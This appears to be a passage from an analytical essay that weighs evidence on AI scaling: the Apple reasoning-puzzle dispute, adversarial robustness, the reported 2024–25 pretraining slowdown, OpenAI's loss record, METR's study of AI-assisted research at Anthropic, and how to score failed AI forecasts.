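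Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time and let the model continue from where it had stopped. This should have prevented the failures if long answers had caused them, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. In River Crossing they used only solvable puzzles, and the model reliably solved even one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The experiment had only ten trials per puzzle and used a model that Apple had not tested, but it supports the objection about impossible puzzles and counts against the one about length.

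The falls in the table may also come from small errors building up, as in the earlier example of ten-step tasks. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of moves usually solves five disks and rarely solves eight. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) report sharp falls on nine puzzles, in tests of models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They treat an abrupt fall as a sign that a model is matching patterns rather than reasoning. But they also give the formula behind the table's last column, which predicts a sharp fall on whole puzzles even when accuracy on single moves stays constant. A constant error rate doesn't explain everything Apple found, though, because Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten.

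If small errors in carrying out the moves are the problem, catching them should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) split a 20-disk Hanoi puzzle into tiny steps and chose each one by a vote among the model's answers. This method completed more than a million moves without an error. Splitting the task into somewhat larger pieces had not been enough for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that voting does not always work. They gave the models the correct strategy, to test only whether they could carry it out, and allowed no tools. In Checker Jumping the models were almost always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones. Voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes nearly every time. Pushkin and Abbé therefore had the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, and combined predictions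 that started from neighbouring positions. With 17 checkers on each side, GPT-5.2 never finished the puzzle by voting alone but finished it 80% of the time with the new method.

Letting a model write a program is a more practical remedy. Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves Hanoi with 15 disks and reported very high accuracy in a few trials. But the program is a textbook example, so a model could have memorised it. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) avoided this problem by using randomly generated logical formulas. The model saw the first part of a formula and some new data, and had to work out the next term. A random guess would be right one time in 220.

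| Terms already given | Opus 4.8, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | Opus 4.8, with code | GPT-5.6 Sol, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| 255 | 0 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 49 of 50 | 44 of 46 |

Koplow and colleagues also tested whether the models needed to run the code. They let two smaller models solve one step with code, then left the successful program in view for the next step but did not let the models run it. Both models had written the right program but could not carry out its steps themselves, and they fell to near chance even with three opportunities to revise their answers.

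The collapse Apple described is real for models working without tools, and something like it still occurred in 2026. The larger conclusion, that it reveals a barrier to general reasoning, has much weaker support. A person who couldn't write out a thousand Hanoi moves without a slip might still be a good mathematician. Koplow and colleagues write that reported solutions to open problems, such as the one in OpenAI's September 2026 paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, suggest that reasoning models have some ability to solve problems unlike those in their training.

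Long tasks are still harder for models than short ones. *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which has models write programs that simulate events in a 3D world, found that GPT-6 Astra's score on one kind of task fell to about a fifth of its short-task level when 13 events had to follow from one another. The same model's score fell least when it worked through OpenAI's coding tool Codex. In the simulated research projects of *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a strong model completed 8 of 14 eight-stage projects, while a reference solver completed 13. In even longer trial projects, models kept working out facts they had forgotten until their budget ran out. Executing simple moves perfectly would not fix that, because these projects also require memory and planning.

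### Attacks that scale has not stopped

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model fail, often so slightly that a person would not notice. Gwern predicted in 2022 that this problem would disappear in the largest vision models without special defences. The prediction relied on a theoretical argument that a network needs far more parameters to fit its data smoothly than just to fit it. When the fit is smooth, tiny changes to an image have little effect on the model's output. In 2025 Gwern added the note "not yet proven, line of research abandoned", and attributed this partly to a shift towards smaller models.

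This explanation is plausible, but Gwern did not give a size at which vision models should be robust, so a defender can call any vulnerable model too small.

Vision research offers the prediction some support. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested vision models of many sizes and found that the rate of successful attacks fell from nearly 50% for small models to below 15% for the largest. The fitted line drops by 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, which gives a testable prediction of about 7% for a model with 10 billion parameters. But these rates are averages over random changes, masks over parts of the image, and ordinary damage such as blur. An attacker who searches for the most harmful change to each image is much harder to defend against.

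Results against that kind of attacker are worse. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues considered CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. By 2024 the most accurate classifiers got almost 100% of the unaltered images right. When an attacker could change every pixel by a small amount, even the most robust classifiers, which were different models, got barely more than 70% right. In FAR AI's talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, the speaker counted about 10,000 papers on adversarial examples and said nobody yet knew how to solve the problem.

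Language models are much larger than most vision models, so they offer some evidence of how size affects robustness. *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (2024) tested whether the gains reported for vision models also occurred in language models. The later and broader *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* found that larger models were not consistently more robust unless they had explicit safety training. Larger models did, however, need fewer examples in adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacks. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) similarly found that the resistance of document-search models to attack followed a scaling law only after they had trained on attacks.

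Gwern's prediction was about vision models, so the language results do not strictly refute it, but they do count against the broader idea that scale alone brings robustness. A defender could reply that adversarial training is a known method that companies can also scale. This would protect the sufficiency claim, but Gwern had predicted that special defences would be unnecessary. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* still treated the problem as unsolved in March 2026.

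### Which defences held up

The table compares the defences by what each one implied should happen next.

| Defence | What should happen if it is right | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The models in the contest were too small | Scores recover in larger models | Strong recovery on a few tasks, none for GPT-4 on Memo Trap |
| Better models will combine objects correctly | At least three of five prompts by June 2025 | Five of five |
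| Some River Crossing puzzles were impossible | Models solve the possible ones | Gemini 2.5 Pro solved most kinds |
| The Hanoi answers were too long | Models succeed a few moves at a time | Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed from about eight disks |
| Models know the method but slip in carrying it out | Code or error-checking restores accuracy | It did, on several puzzles |
| Vision models are still too small | The largest ones resist attacks | Not yet shown |

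The best defences led people to run an experiment that could have counted against them. In the Apple dispute, the diagnosis of poor execution was much more useful than the complaint about length because it showed researchers what to change. The objection about impossible puzzles rests on a mathematical proof, so it didn't need to be tested on a model, but it removed only part of the evidence against reasoning models and gave no reason to think they could solve the remaining puzzles.

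Only one of these comparisons varied mainly the size of the model. Wei and colleagues used the contest's exact prompts on PaLM models of several sizes, so the recoveries they found are good evidence about scale. The image models changed in many ways between 2022 and 2025, and the puzzle results improved because researchers added tools, voting and checks. These results support the trend claim much more than the claim that lower loss brings new abilities.

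Prompt injection and adversarial examples are the two weaknesses that have lasted longest, perhaps because both involve an opponent who chooses the input. Suppose a model handles 99.9% of inputs correctly. An ordinary user would rarely see it fail, but an attacker who can try 5,000 independent variations would have a 99.3% chance of finding one that works. If the model failed a tenth as often, the attacker would still have a 39% chance. Scale could therefore keep making models more reliable in ordinary use for years without making them safe from attack.

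We cannot infer from these four cases what share of anomalies scaling eventually resolves. They are famous because people argued about them, and people argue most about failures that seem important and may soon disappear. The list would omit a task that models failed in 2022 and still fail if nobody bet on it or wrote a rebuttal about it, as well as a failure that a developer quietly fixed before anyone published it. Alexander wrote in 2025 that whenever people had said AI could never do something without real understanding, it had gone on to do it by better pattern-matching. He may be right about the examples he remembers, but sceptics could also list failures that lasted.

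We could learn little from even a random sample of four anomalies. If three of the four had been fully resolved, a 95% confidence interval for the share of all anomalies that get resolved would run from about 19% to 99%. A complete list made in advance would be more informative. The eleven contest tasks are one such list, and their data are public. Anyone with access to current models could run all eleven again with the original prompts and report every result, including any tasks on which the models still do worse than their smallest predecessors.

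## The reported wall in pretraining and the change of what was scaled

In late 2024 journalists reported that the largest new models at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had disappointed the companies that made them. The failures in the previous section each concerned one kind of task, but these reports seemed to count against scaling as a whole, because the companies were spending more on pretraining and apparently getting smaller improvements. Over the following year the companies put more of their compute into reinforcement learning and long written reasoning. Defenders said scaling had continued in a new form, while critics objected that the defenders were now defending a different claim.

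### The disappointing models of 2024 and 2025

Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* collected the reports in December 2024. Bloomberg reported that the next version of Gemini was falling short of Google's expectations and that Anthropic was behind schedule with Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model in its family. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Sutskever told Reuters in November that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

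At the same time, smaller models were doing better than expected. Anthropic said that its mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the older and larger Claude 3 Opus on several benchmarks. The research firm SemiAnalysis disputed the bad news about Claude 3.5 Opus. It said that Anthropic had finished the model, that the model had improved as much as its size implied, and that Anthropic was using it to write training data for Sonnet and to judge Sonnet's answers. Anthropic had a plausible motive for not selling the large model. It charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it had little reason to sell a large model if it could transfer most of that model's ability to a small one. But Anthropic did not release Claude 3.5 Opus, so outsiders could not check either account.

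OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed that OpenAI thought it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. GPT-5 followed in August and let down many users who had expected another leap like the one to GPT-4. By the end of the year Sutskever was saying that the age of scaling had given way to an age of research. He had told Reuters much the same a year earlier. (His new company had far less money than its rivals, so he also had a commercial reason to prefer research to size.)

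Several of these anomalies overlap. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5, so the 2024 report and the poor reception in 2025 concern the same training run. GPT-5 probably used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, so its reception is weak evidence of what a larger pretraining run would achieve. Sutskever's opinion may well have been based on the same results as the news reports. That leaves about three disappointing training runs, one at each company, and there is a contrary account of one of them.

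### Six meanings of "scaling breaks down"

People who said in 2024 that scaling was breaking down could have meant at least six things, and news reports rarely made clear which.

| Possible meaning | Evidence from 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|
| The reducible loss no longer follows a power law | Nobody published a curve of loss against compute that bent |
| Loss follows the law, but abilities no longer improve | Orion was better than earlier models, and GPT-4.5 scored ten points above GPT-4o |
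| Abilities improve, but too little to justify the cost | Orion's modest gain and the preference for mid-sized models fit this |
| One of these problems remains even with better or artificial data | OpenAI staff told The Information that artificial data made the new model too much like older ones |
| Pretraining, reasoning and agents all fail to gain from more compute | Reasoning models improved quickly |
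| Nothing that companies can enlarge within a few years will justify data centres costing about $100 billion | Too early to tell in 2024, but companies kept building |

The news reports best support the third meaning, that the gains were too small for their price. This matters a great deal to a company deciding what to build, but it does not contradict the loss-scaling claim, which has always implied diminishing returns. Nor does it contradict the capability-scaling claim, unless its defenders had said how large the gains would be. It does count against the narrow form of the sufficiency claim, that larger pretraining runs alone are enough for general intelligence, because in practice they cannot be enough if nobody can afford them.

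Sutskever's remark about a plateau could have any of the first three meanings, and enthusiasts were often just as vague. "Scaling works" could mean that loss follows a curve, that customers will pay for the next model, or that some use of extra compute still helps.

### Whether GPT-4.5 fell short of the forecast

A model can disappoint people who expected too much and still be as good as a scaling law predicts. Defenders tried to check whether this was true of GPT-4.5. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tymychow estimated how benchmark performance had risen with pretraining compute in earlier models, then used that trend to predict GPT-4.5's performance from its compute. A second method started from GPT-4 and used the increase in "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Assuming efficiency grew fourfold a year, the two methods gave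 very similar forecasts.

TBPN Digest's *Pre-training isn't dead* (2025), which summarizes what appears to be the same work, reports that GPT-4.5 landed roughly on the line, a little above it in some areas and a little below in others. This is a reasonable reply to people who called the model a failure of scaling, but it is not a severe test, because the analysts chose the benchmarks and the form of the curve after OpenAI had released the model, and they had to estimate its compute from outside.

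The loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 allow another check, but they don't settle the matter either. Suppose that GPT-4.5 had ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whose loss was about 0.91. The formula for the loss-scaling claim then gives a forecast for GPT-4.5 that depends on the irreducible loss and the exponent:

| Irreducible loss | Forecast with exponent 0.05 | Forecast with exponent 0.155 |
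|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.865 | 0.787 |
| 0.70 | 0.887 | 0.847 |

The actual loss was 0.876, which is better than one of these forecasts and worse than the other three. GPT-4.5 fell well short if the higher exponent is right for OpenAI's code, but did about as well as it should have if the lower one is. Outsiders do not know either number or the true increase in compute. Even a clear shortfall could have come from a badly tuned run, as with the small models in Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 study.

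### The charge of a shell game

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Alongside them, it published graphs showing that their accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose with the compute used in reinforcement learning and with the compute used to answer. That November, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke of "the emergence of a new scaling law" based on inference compute.

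Marcus called this a shell game, after the street swindle in which a pea is never under the cup that the player picks. Marcus had three objections:

- The new laws are empirical generalisations like the old one, so they will run out too.
- Longer reasoning is expensive and helps only on some problems. Marcus guessed that it would work best in closed domains such as mathematics, where developers can generate plenty of reliable training data, and less well on open-ended tasks.
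- The word "scaling" has lost its meaning. It used to promise a definite level of performance for a given amount of data and compute, and companies made expensive bets on that promise. Now it means only that models will get better somehow if developers can keep adjusting something.

The last objection is the best of the three. A claim that allows any mixture of pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference compute can survive the failure of any one of them as long as another still works. However, Marcus exaggerates how precise the old promise was. The 2020 laws predicted loss quite precisely but never predicted how well a model would write or reason.

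Defenders have two good answers. The first is about timing. OpenAI released o1-preview two months before the news reports, so it did not invent reasoning models in response to them, though it may already have known that Orion was disappointing. The idea was also older than the trouble with pretraining. Noam Brown of OpenAI said in October 2024 that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds about a hand had helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Amodei's list of what matters, which he dates to 2017, also allowed for reinforcement learning.

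The second answer is that the new approach produced the gains predicted for it, as Lakatos's test requires. If reasoning training had been a dead end, progress after September 2024 should have continued at about the old rate. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capabilities index rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. OpenAI's models gained 4.4 points in four months, from 142.7 for o1 in December 2024 to 147.1 for o3 in April 2025. At the slower rate, they would have gained 2 points.

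In a separate analysis, Epoch AI looked for an acceleration on four measures of ability and found none on one of them, WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. A single straight line fitted those scores best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not used reinforcement learning to train models for such conditions. If so, the gains from the new kind of scaling depend on what companies train for, much as Marcus guessed.

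The revised programme was progressive by Lakatos's standard, but it earned only modest credit by Meehl's because its prediction was so loose. OpenAI's graphs had no numbers on the compute axis, so nobody outside the company could work out how much accuracy a given amount of compute would produce. The axis was also logarithmic, which makes large increases in compute look small. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%. The line for reinforcement learning was about half as steep, so the same improvement would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times the compute.

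Marcus's complaint and the defenders' reply are about different claims. The success of o3 does not support the view that larger pretraining runs would be enough, and those who had always counted reinforcement learning as part of scaling can't cite the accuracy of the 2020 loss curves as evidence for the newer methods.

In late 2025, Marcus went further in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*. He said that more and more leading figures at NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, were giving up on scaling, and he recommended systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning and explicit models of the world. This is evidence of what Kuhn would have called a crisis, but within a year OpenAI had published measurements that suggested the opposite.

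### OpenAI's loss record

Pachocki's November 2026 post states only a few of OpenAI's losses in words. The table adds the figures Kaplan released and comparisons by Zvi and Microsoft.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 |
| GPT-5.2 | close to GPT-4's |
| GPT-5.5 | close to GPT-4.5's |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | near 0.82 |
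| The model behind the mathematics results | about 0.76 |
| A later internal model | lower still |

OpenAI's text doesn't name the model at 0.76. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, infers from the graph's labels that it was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the record as confirmation from inside a closed laboratory that pretraining had not stalled. That is right for 2026, but the flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, interrupted only by the larger GPT-4.5, gives some support to those who had reported a slowdown in the years before.

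Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the graph, leaving out the latest internal model, and put the break between them in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The earlier rate averages very uneven progress, because the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.08 and the next three years lowered it very little further. A line starting at GPT-4 would be flatter, and the ratio would be larger. The end of the long flat stretch therefore matters more than the exact ratio.

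The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph might come from the way loss was measured. Zvi, who reports this, doubts it but notes that the sample of held-out code is small. One possible fault is that OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and the new one into 950. A model with a loss of 0.91 per old token has a total loss of 910 on the file. An equally good model with the new tokenizer would have a loss of 910/950, or 0.958 per token, and look worse. The true improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would then be 0.054 instead of 0.006. Such an error would hide progress before 2025, but it could not produce the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. Reporting loss per byte instead of per token would remove the problem.

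The choice of test text also matters. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI staff explaining that their internal code makes a very good test because they know it isn't public, so a model can't have memorised it from the web. But a company that trains its models on more and better code will lower their loss on this test by more than their loss on novels or legal documents. Pachocki concedes a similar point when he calls code a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data.

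Microsoft's figure for MAI-2 Base and the curve Kaplan published for Anthropic's own models make a pure artefact less likely, since they come from two other companies. The Anthropic curve also falls over time.

### Why loss against date is the wrong graph

OpenAI's record cannot test the loss-scaling claim, since it leaves out compute. A perfectly smooth law can produce a sharp break in time. Suppose that loss follows this formula exactly, where C is training compute as a multiple of GPT-4's:

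L = 0.60 + 0.31/C^0.155

Suppose also that the company keeps its pretraining runs small for almost three years and then scales them up quickly. The compute figures here are invented.

| Date | Compute | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 1 | 0.910 |
| December 2025 | 1.24 | 0.900 |
| Spring 2026 | 10 | 0.817 |
| Autumn 2026 | 71 | 0.760 |

When plotted against date, these losses plateau and then fall steeply. The scaling law stayed the same throughout, but someone looking at the graph might have announced its failure in December 2025 and a breakthrough a year later.

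The opposite mistake, crediting compute for gains that came from elsewhere, is also possible. If extra compute had stopped helping in 2025 and OpenAI had then found much better training data, the loss would still have fallen in 2026. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much such improvements can contribute. They took the publicly known training recipe and the public text collection of each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data improved results as much as using 12 times more compute would have, and better architectures and training methods as much as using 3.7 times more. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 could match a 2019 model with about 1/44 of the compute. The largest of these runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, so the figures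 may be quite different for models trained with millions of times more compute.

To separate the causes, OpenAI would have to publish the compute, model size and amount of data for each point, or train an old recipe at the new scale.

### What caused the acceleration

gw offers the most ordinary explanation for the break in OpenAI's record, and considers it common knowledge that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming together. By gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of accumulated improvements at once and then used compute it had previously been unable to use well. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have left time for a larger run, since outsiders usually estimate that the biggest runs take three or four months.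 gw does not insist that this explanation is true but thinks it should be the default until someone offers a better one.

OpenAI's explanation is similar. Pachocki attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. Both accounts came after the fall, so neither predicted it. But both imply that the rate should drop once the backlog of improvements runs out, whereas an acceleration driven by AI research should continue or grow.

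Anthropic's progress also sped up. METR, an outside group, investigated using internal data and interviews with about 15 key staff, and published the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Zvi quotes its main findings. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. That fits Kaplan's later disclosure, reported by IT之家, that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, and many used far less.

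METR ruled out compute only as the reason for the *change* in speed. Compute may have kept growing at its old pace and contributing as much as before, so the study does not show that Anthropic's models improve without more compute.

METR thinks most of the present acceleration probably comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) gives the estimate as about 80%, which would be roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9 if the rate rose from 1 to 1.9. METR stresses the uncertainty and says other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the argument on trust.

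The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), offers a rival explanation for why Anthropic's models suddenly began improving twice as fast in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have scaled up reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. Progress at the frontier also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, but that change came almost entirely from OpenAI, and Anthropic's models showed no such break. The two breaks look much the same, with steady progress after each doubling, and nobody credits AI assistance for OpenAI's, because the coding agents of 2024 were too weak. Two doublings in a row would also have made progress at the frontier four times as fast as it originally was, which has not happened.

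This objection is strong because it explains both breaks by one cause that already had independent support. It fits less well with the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, which scored seven points above its predecessor with almost the same pretraining loss. Anthropic was therefore already getting substantial gains from later training before its trend changed. The next year or so should help to decide between the explanations. Progress should speed up further as AI assistants improve if their help is the main cause, but the new rate should stay roughly constant if the cause was a late start in reinforcement learning.

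The shape of the change is uncertain too. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data also fit a sudden jump with Claude Mythos, a new and larger class of model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had argued against a jump alone but not against this combination. Anthropic said it could confidently attribute the gains it had identified in the first Mythos model to human research, but it did not publish the details.

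Symbolic tools are another possible explanation. Marcus attributes much of the recent progress to them and thinks their success vindicates combining neural networks with symbols. Tools cannot explain the fall in OpenAI's loss, because a pretrained model predicts the test text without using any, but they could explain part of the rise in benchmark scores. The WeirdML result gives this some support, since WeirdML was the only measure that showed no acceleration and the only one that denied models outside tools. However, it also limited the number of attempts, so it does not isolate the effect of tools. Running the same models on the same tasks with and without a code interpreter would isolate that effect.

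### The case that scaling is running out of road

Twelve days before Raschka's post, a panel of experts had reached a gloomier conclusion. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the third of the five-yearly assessments of the field published by Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). The panel's 12 members, led by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, credit scaling with the main advances of the previous five years, but say that new high-quality data is running short and that compute for the largest models costs too much. They expect the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

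Two of their predictions are compatible with the defenders' position. More time to reason means more inference compute, which Nadella had counted as scaling two years earlier. Smarter algorithms make each unit of compute more productive, so a company that finds them may want more compute, not less. The panel also found that AI was "not yet paying its way" and that its effect did not show up in macroeconomic data. These findings are a good reason to doubt that investors will fund ever larger training runs, but they are not evidence about what such runs would achieve.

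Sara Hooker, a computer scientist on the panel, had made a related argument in an essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, that the relation between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. The essay points to small recent models that outperform much larger old ones. Because Hooker helped write the AI100 report, the essay and the report should not count as independent opinions.

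Small models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet have outperformed older, larger ones such as Claude 3 Opus, so size alone does not determine performance. Patel and Han's experiment suggests why this is possible. But the new small models also differ from the old large ones in their data and training methods, and developers often use large models to train small ones. If SemiAnalysis was right about Claude 3.5 Opus, the improved Sonnet owed part of its ability to a larger model that customers never saw. A fair test of whether size still matters would train a large and a small model on the same data with the same up-to-date methods.

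The panel warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it. OpenAI's record, published the same month, is some evidence against the idea that the shortage of data had already halted progress in pretraining. The shortage may still be real, because the fall may have come from using the available data better, and such gains may be harder to repeat.

### Which claims gained and which lost

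The findings have different effects on the claims that people defend under the name of scaling.

| Finding | Claims it helps | Claims it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Disappointing large models, 2024–25 | None | Sufficiency, if it relies on larger pretraining runs alone |
| Gains from reasoning models | Sufficiency, if known methods include reinforcement learning | Trend claims that assumed the slower earlier rate |
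| OpenAI's falling loss in 2026 | Capability-scaling, modestly, because major mathematical results came with it | Trend claims that assumed a steady fall in loss |
| METR's study of Anthropic | The broad claim that ability keeps rising | Trend claims at the rate of 2024 and early 2025 |
| Marcus's explanation by tools, if correct | None | Capability-scaling, by removing some of its evidence, and sufficiency, if tools count as a new method |
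| The limits stressed by Hooker and AI100 | None | Sufficiency, if data or money runs out first |

The trend claims failed mainly because progress was faster than predicted. How well the sufficiency claim held up depended on how its defenders had defined it. Amodei's definition held up best, and it was also the most permissive.

The loss-scaling claim does not appear in the table. During two years of argument about whether pretraining had hit a wall, there were leaks, disappointed customers, a changed research strategy and finally a graph of 13 models, but no company published the losses of its largest models alongside the compute each had used.

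## What failed forecasts can refute

In 2024 Elon Musk predicted AI "smarter than any one human" by about the end of 2025. *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) traced the forecast to the scaling hypothesis, and the date passed without any such system. The hypothesis may still be right, because a forecaster has to add assumptions about money, hardware and people to get a date from it, and any of these may be wrong.

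### What a date adds to a theory

Suppose a theory correctly predicts that a certain ability will appear when training compute reaches 1,000 times its present level. The theory doesn't include a date. A forecaster who expects compute to grow fourfold a year will predict the ability in five years. If investors become cautious and compute only doubles each year, the ability will take ten years, and the forecast will be wrong even though the theory is true. The forecast can also be too late. If compute grows fourfold as expected, and better algorithms double what each unit of compute achieves every year, the ability will arrive after three years and four months.

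Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress has sped up while each unit of it has become more expensive. If that continues, even a forecast of steady progress assumes that investment will keep rising.

Gwern listed such assumptions in 2022, before there were any misses to explain. He thought hostile researchers or a weak economy might delay progress, but developers could catch up later as long as hardware kept improving. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, could set back chip development permanently, and forecasts of general intelligence by 2029 would then have to be abandoned. China did not invade during the two years that Gwern's predictions covered, so an invasion can't excuse any of the misses.

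Forecasts about jobs also depend on adoption. In 2016 the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better within five years. Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022) replied that AI had not replaced a single radiologist. But Hinton's forecast was about how well deep learning would read scans, and jobs also depend on hospitals, regulators and the rest of a radiologist's work. The essay also said that machine learning for radiology had proved harder than it looked, which is better evidence against Hinton's forecast.

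The theory in the first example is in serious trouble if compute reached 1,000 times its old level and the ability was still missing, but the failed forecast is almost no evidence against it if compute fell short of that level. Musk can't easily blame a shortage of chips, since his company trained Grok 3 with 15 times the compute of Grok 2. But he had not said how much compute his forecast required, so its failure refutes the date and barely weakens the sufficiency claim.

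Anthropic made a better-defined forecast in March 2025. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the company as expecting "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. As of early December 2026, the deadline has not passed. Groundbreaking results in mathematics alone would not fulfil the forecast, which covers most disciplines.

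### How many misses are too many

A forecaster who gives each of several events a 90% chance expects to be wrong about one in ten of them. If the forecaster is well calibrated and ten such events are independent, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one miss is about 65%. The table compares this forecaster with an overconfident one, who also says 90% but whose events happen only 60% of the time.

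| Misses out of ten | Events really happen 90% of the time | Events really happen 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.9% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 38.7% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 19.4% | 12.1% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 21.5% |
| 4 or more | 1.3% | 61.8% |

One miss is the most likely result for the good forecaster, and it is almost ten times as likely for the good forecaster as for the overconfident one. A critic who points to a single miss in such a list is therefore citing evidence in the forecaster's favour. Four or more misses are nearly 50 times as likely if the forecaster is overconfident.

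This assumes that the events are independent, which the events in AI forecasts rarely are. Suppose instead that all ten events will happen if investment continues, that none will happen if it stops, and that it has a 90% chance of continuing. Each event still has a 90% chance. But the chance of at least one miss is now only 10%, and the chance of four or more is also 10%, because a forecaster who misses one event misses them all. The ten results, whether hits or misses, would therefore count as a single result about investment.

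### Marcus and the wall

The title of Marcus's 2022 essay is the best-known sceptical forecast about AI, but the text is more cautious. Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits" and were "perhaps" close to diminishing returns. His evidence was that models larger than GPT-3 had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He called the scaling laws "mere observations that might not hold forever". He also described a late 2021 contest in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries at the dungeon game NetHack by three to one. A forecast that deep learning would still lose at NetHack in five years would have been easy to score, unlike his claim that we "may already" be running into limits.

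Marcus, in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, scored the essay himself in early 2025 and claimed five vindications:

- Scaling alone had not produced general intelligence, and leading figures now agreed that scaling laws are only empirical.
- New models combined neural networks with symbolic methods, as he had recommended.
- There had been only one more huge advance, GPT-4.
- Models still made things up and reasoned badly.
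- Companies with similar models were fighting a price war.

The fourth prediction is the best of these, because the essay had named those weaknesses and new systems still had them. The others support Marcus less. Most enthusiasts did not expect general intelligence by early 2025 either, so its absence hardly favours his view over theirs. His example of a symbolic method was DeepSeek's R1, a neural network whose developers used fixed rules to check some of its answers during training. Marcus had complained that "scaling" had come to cover almost anything, and his use of "neurosymbolic" here is nearly as broad. He says he was agnostic about how many leaps were still to come, so two or three would have fitted his forecast as well as one. He also says he spelled out the argument about prices only in later articles.

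Marcus admitted that he had not foreseen how well a system like OpenAI's Deep Research might work. He also wrote that he had published the essay too soon, but his reason was that the world was not ready for it.

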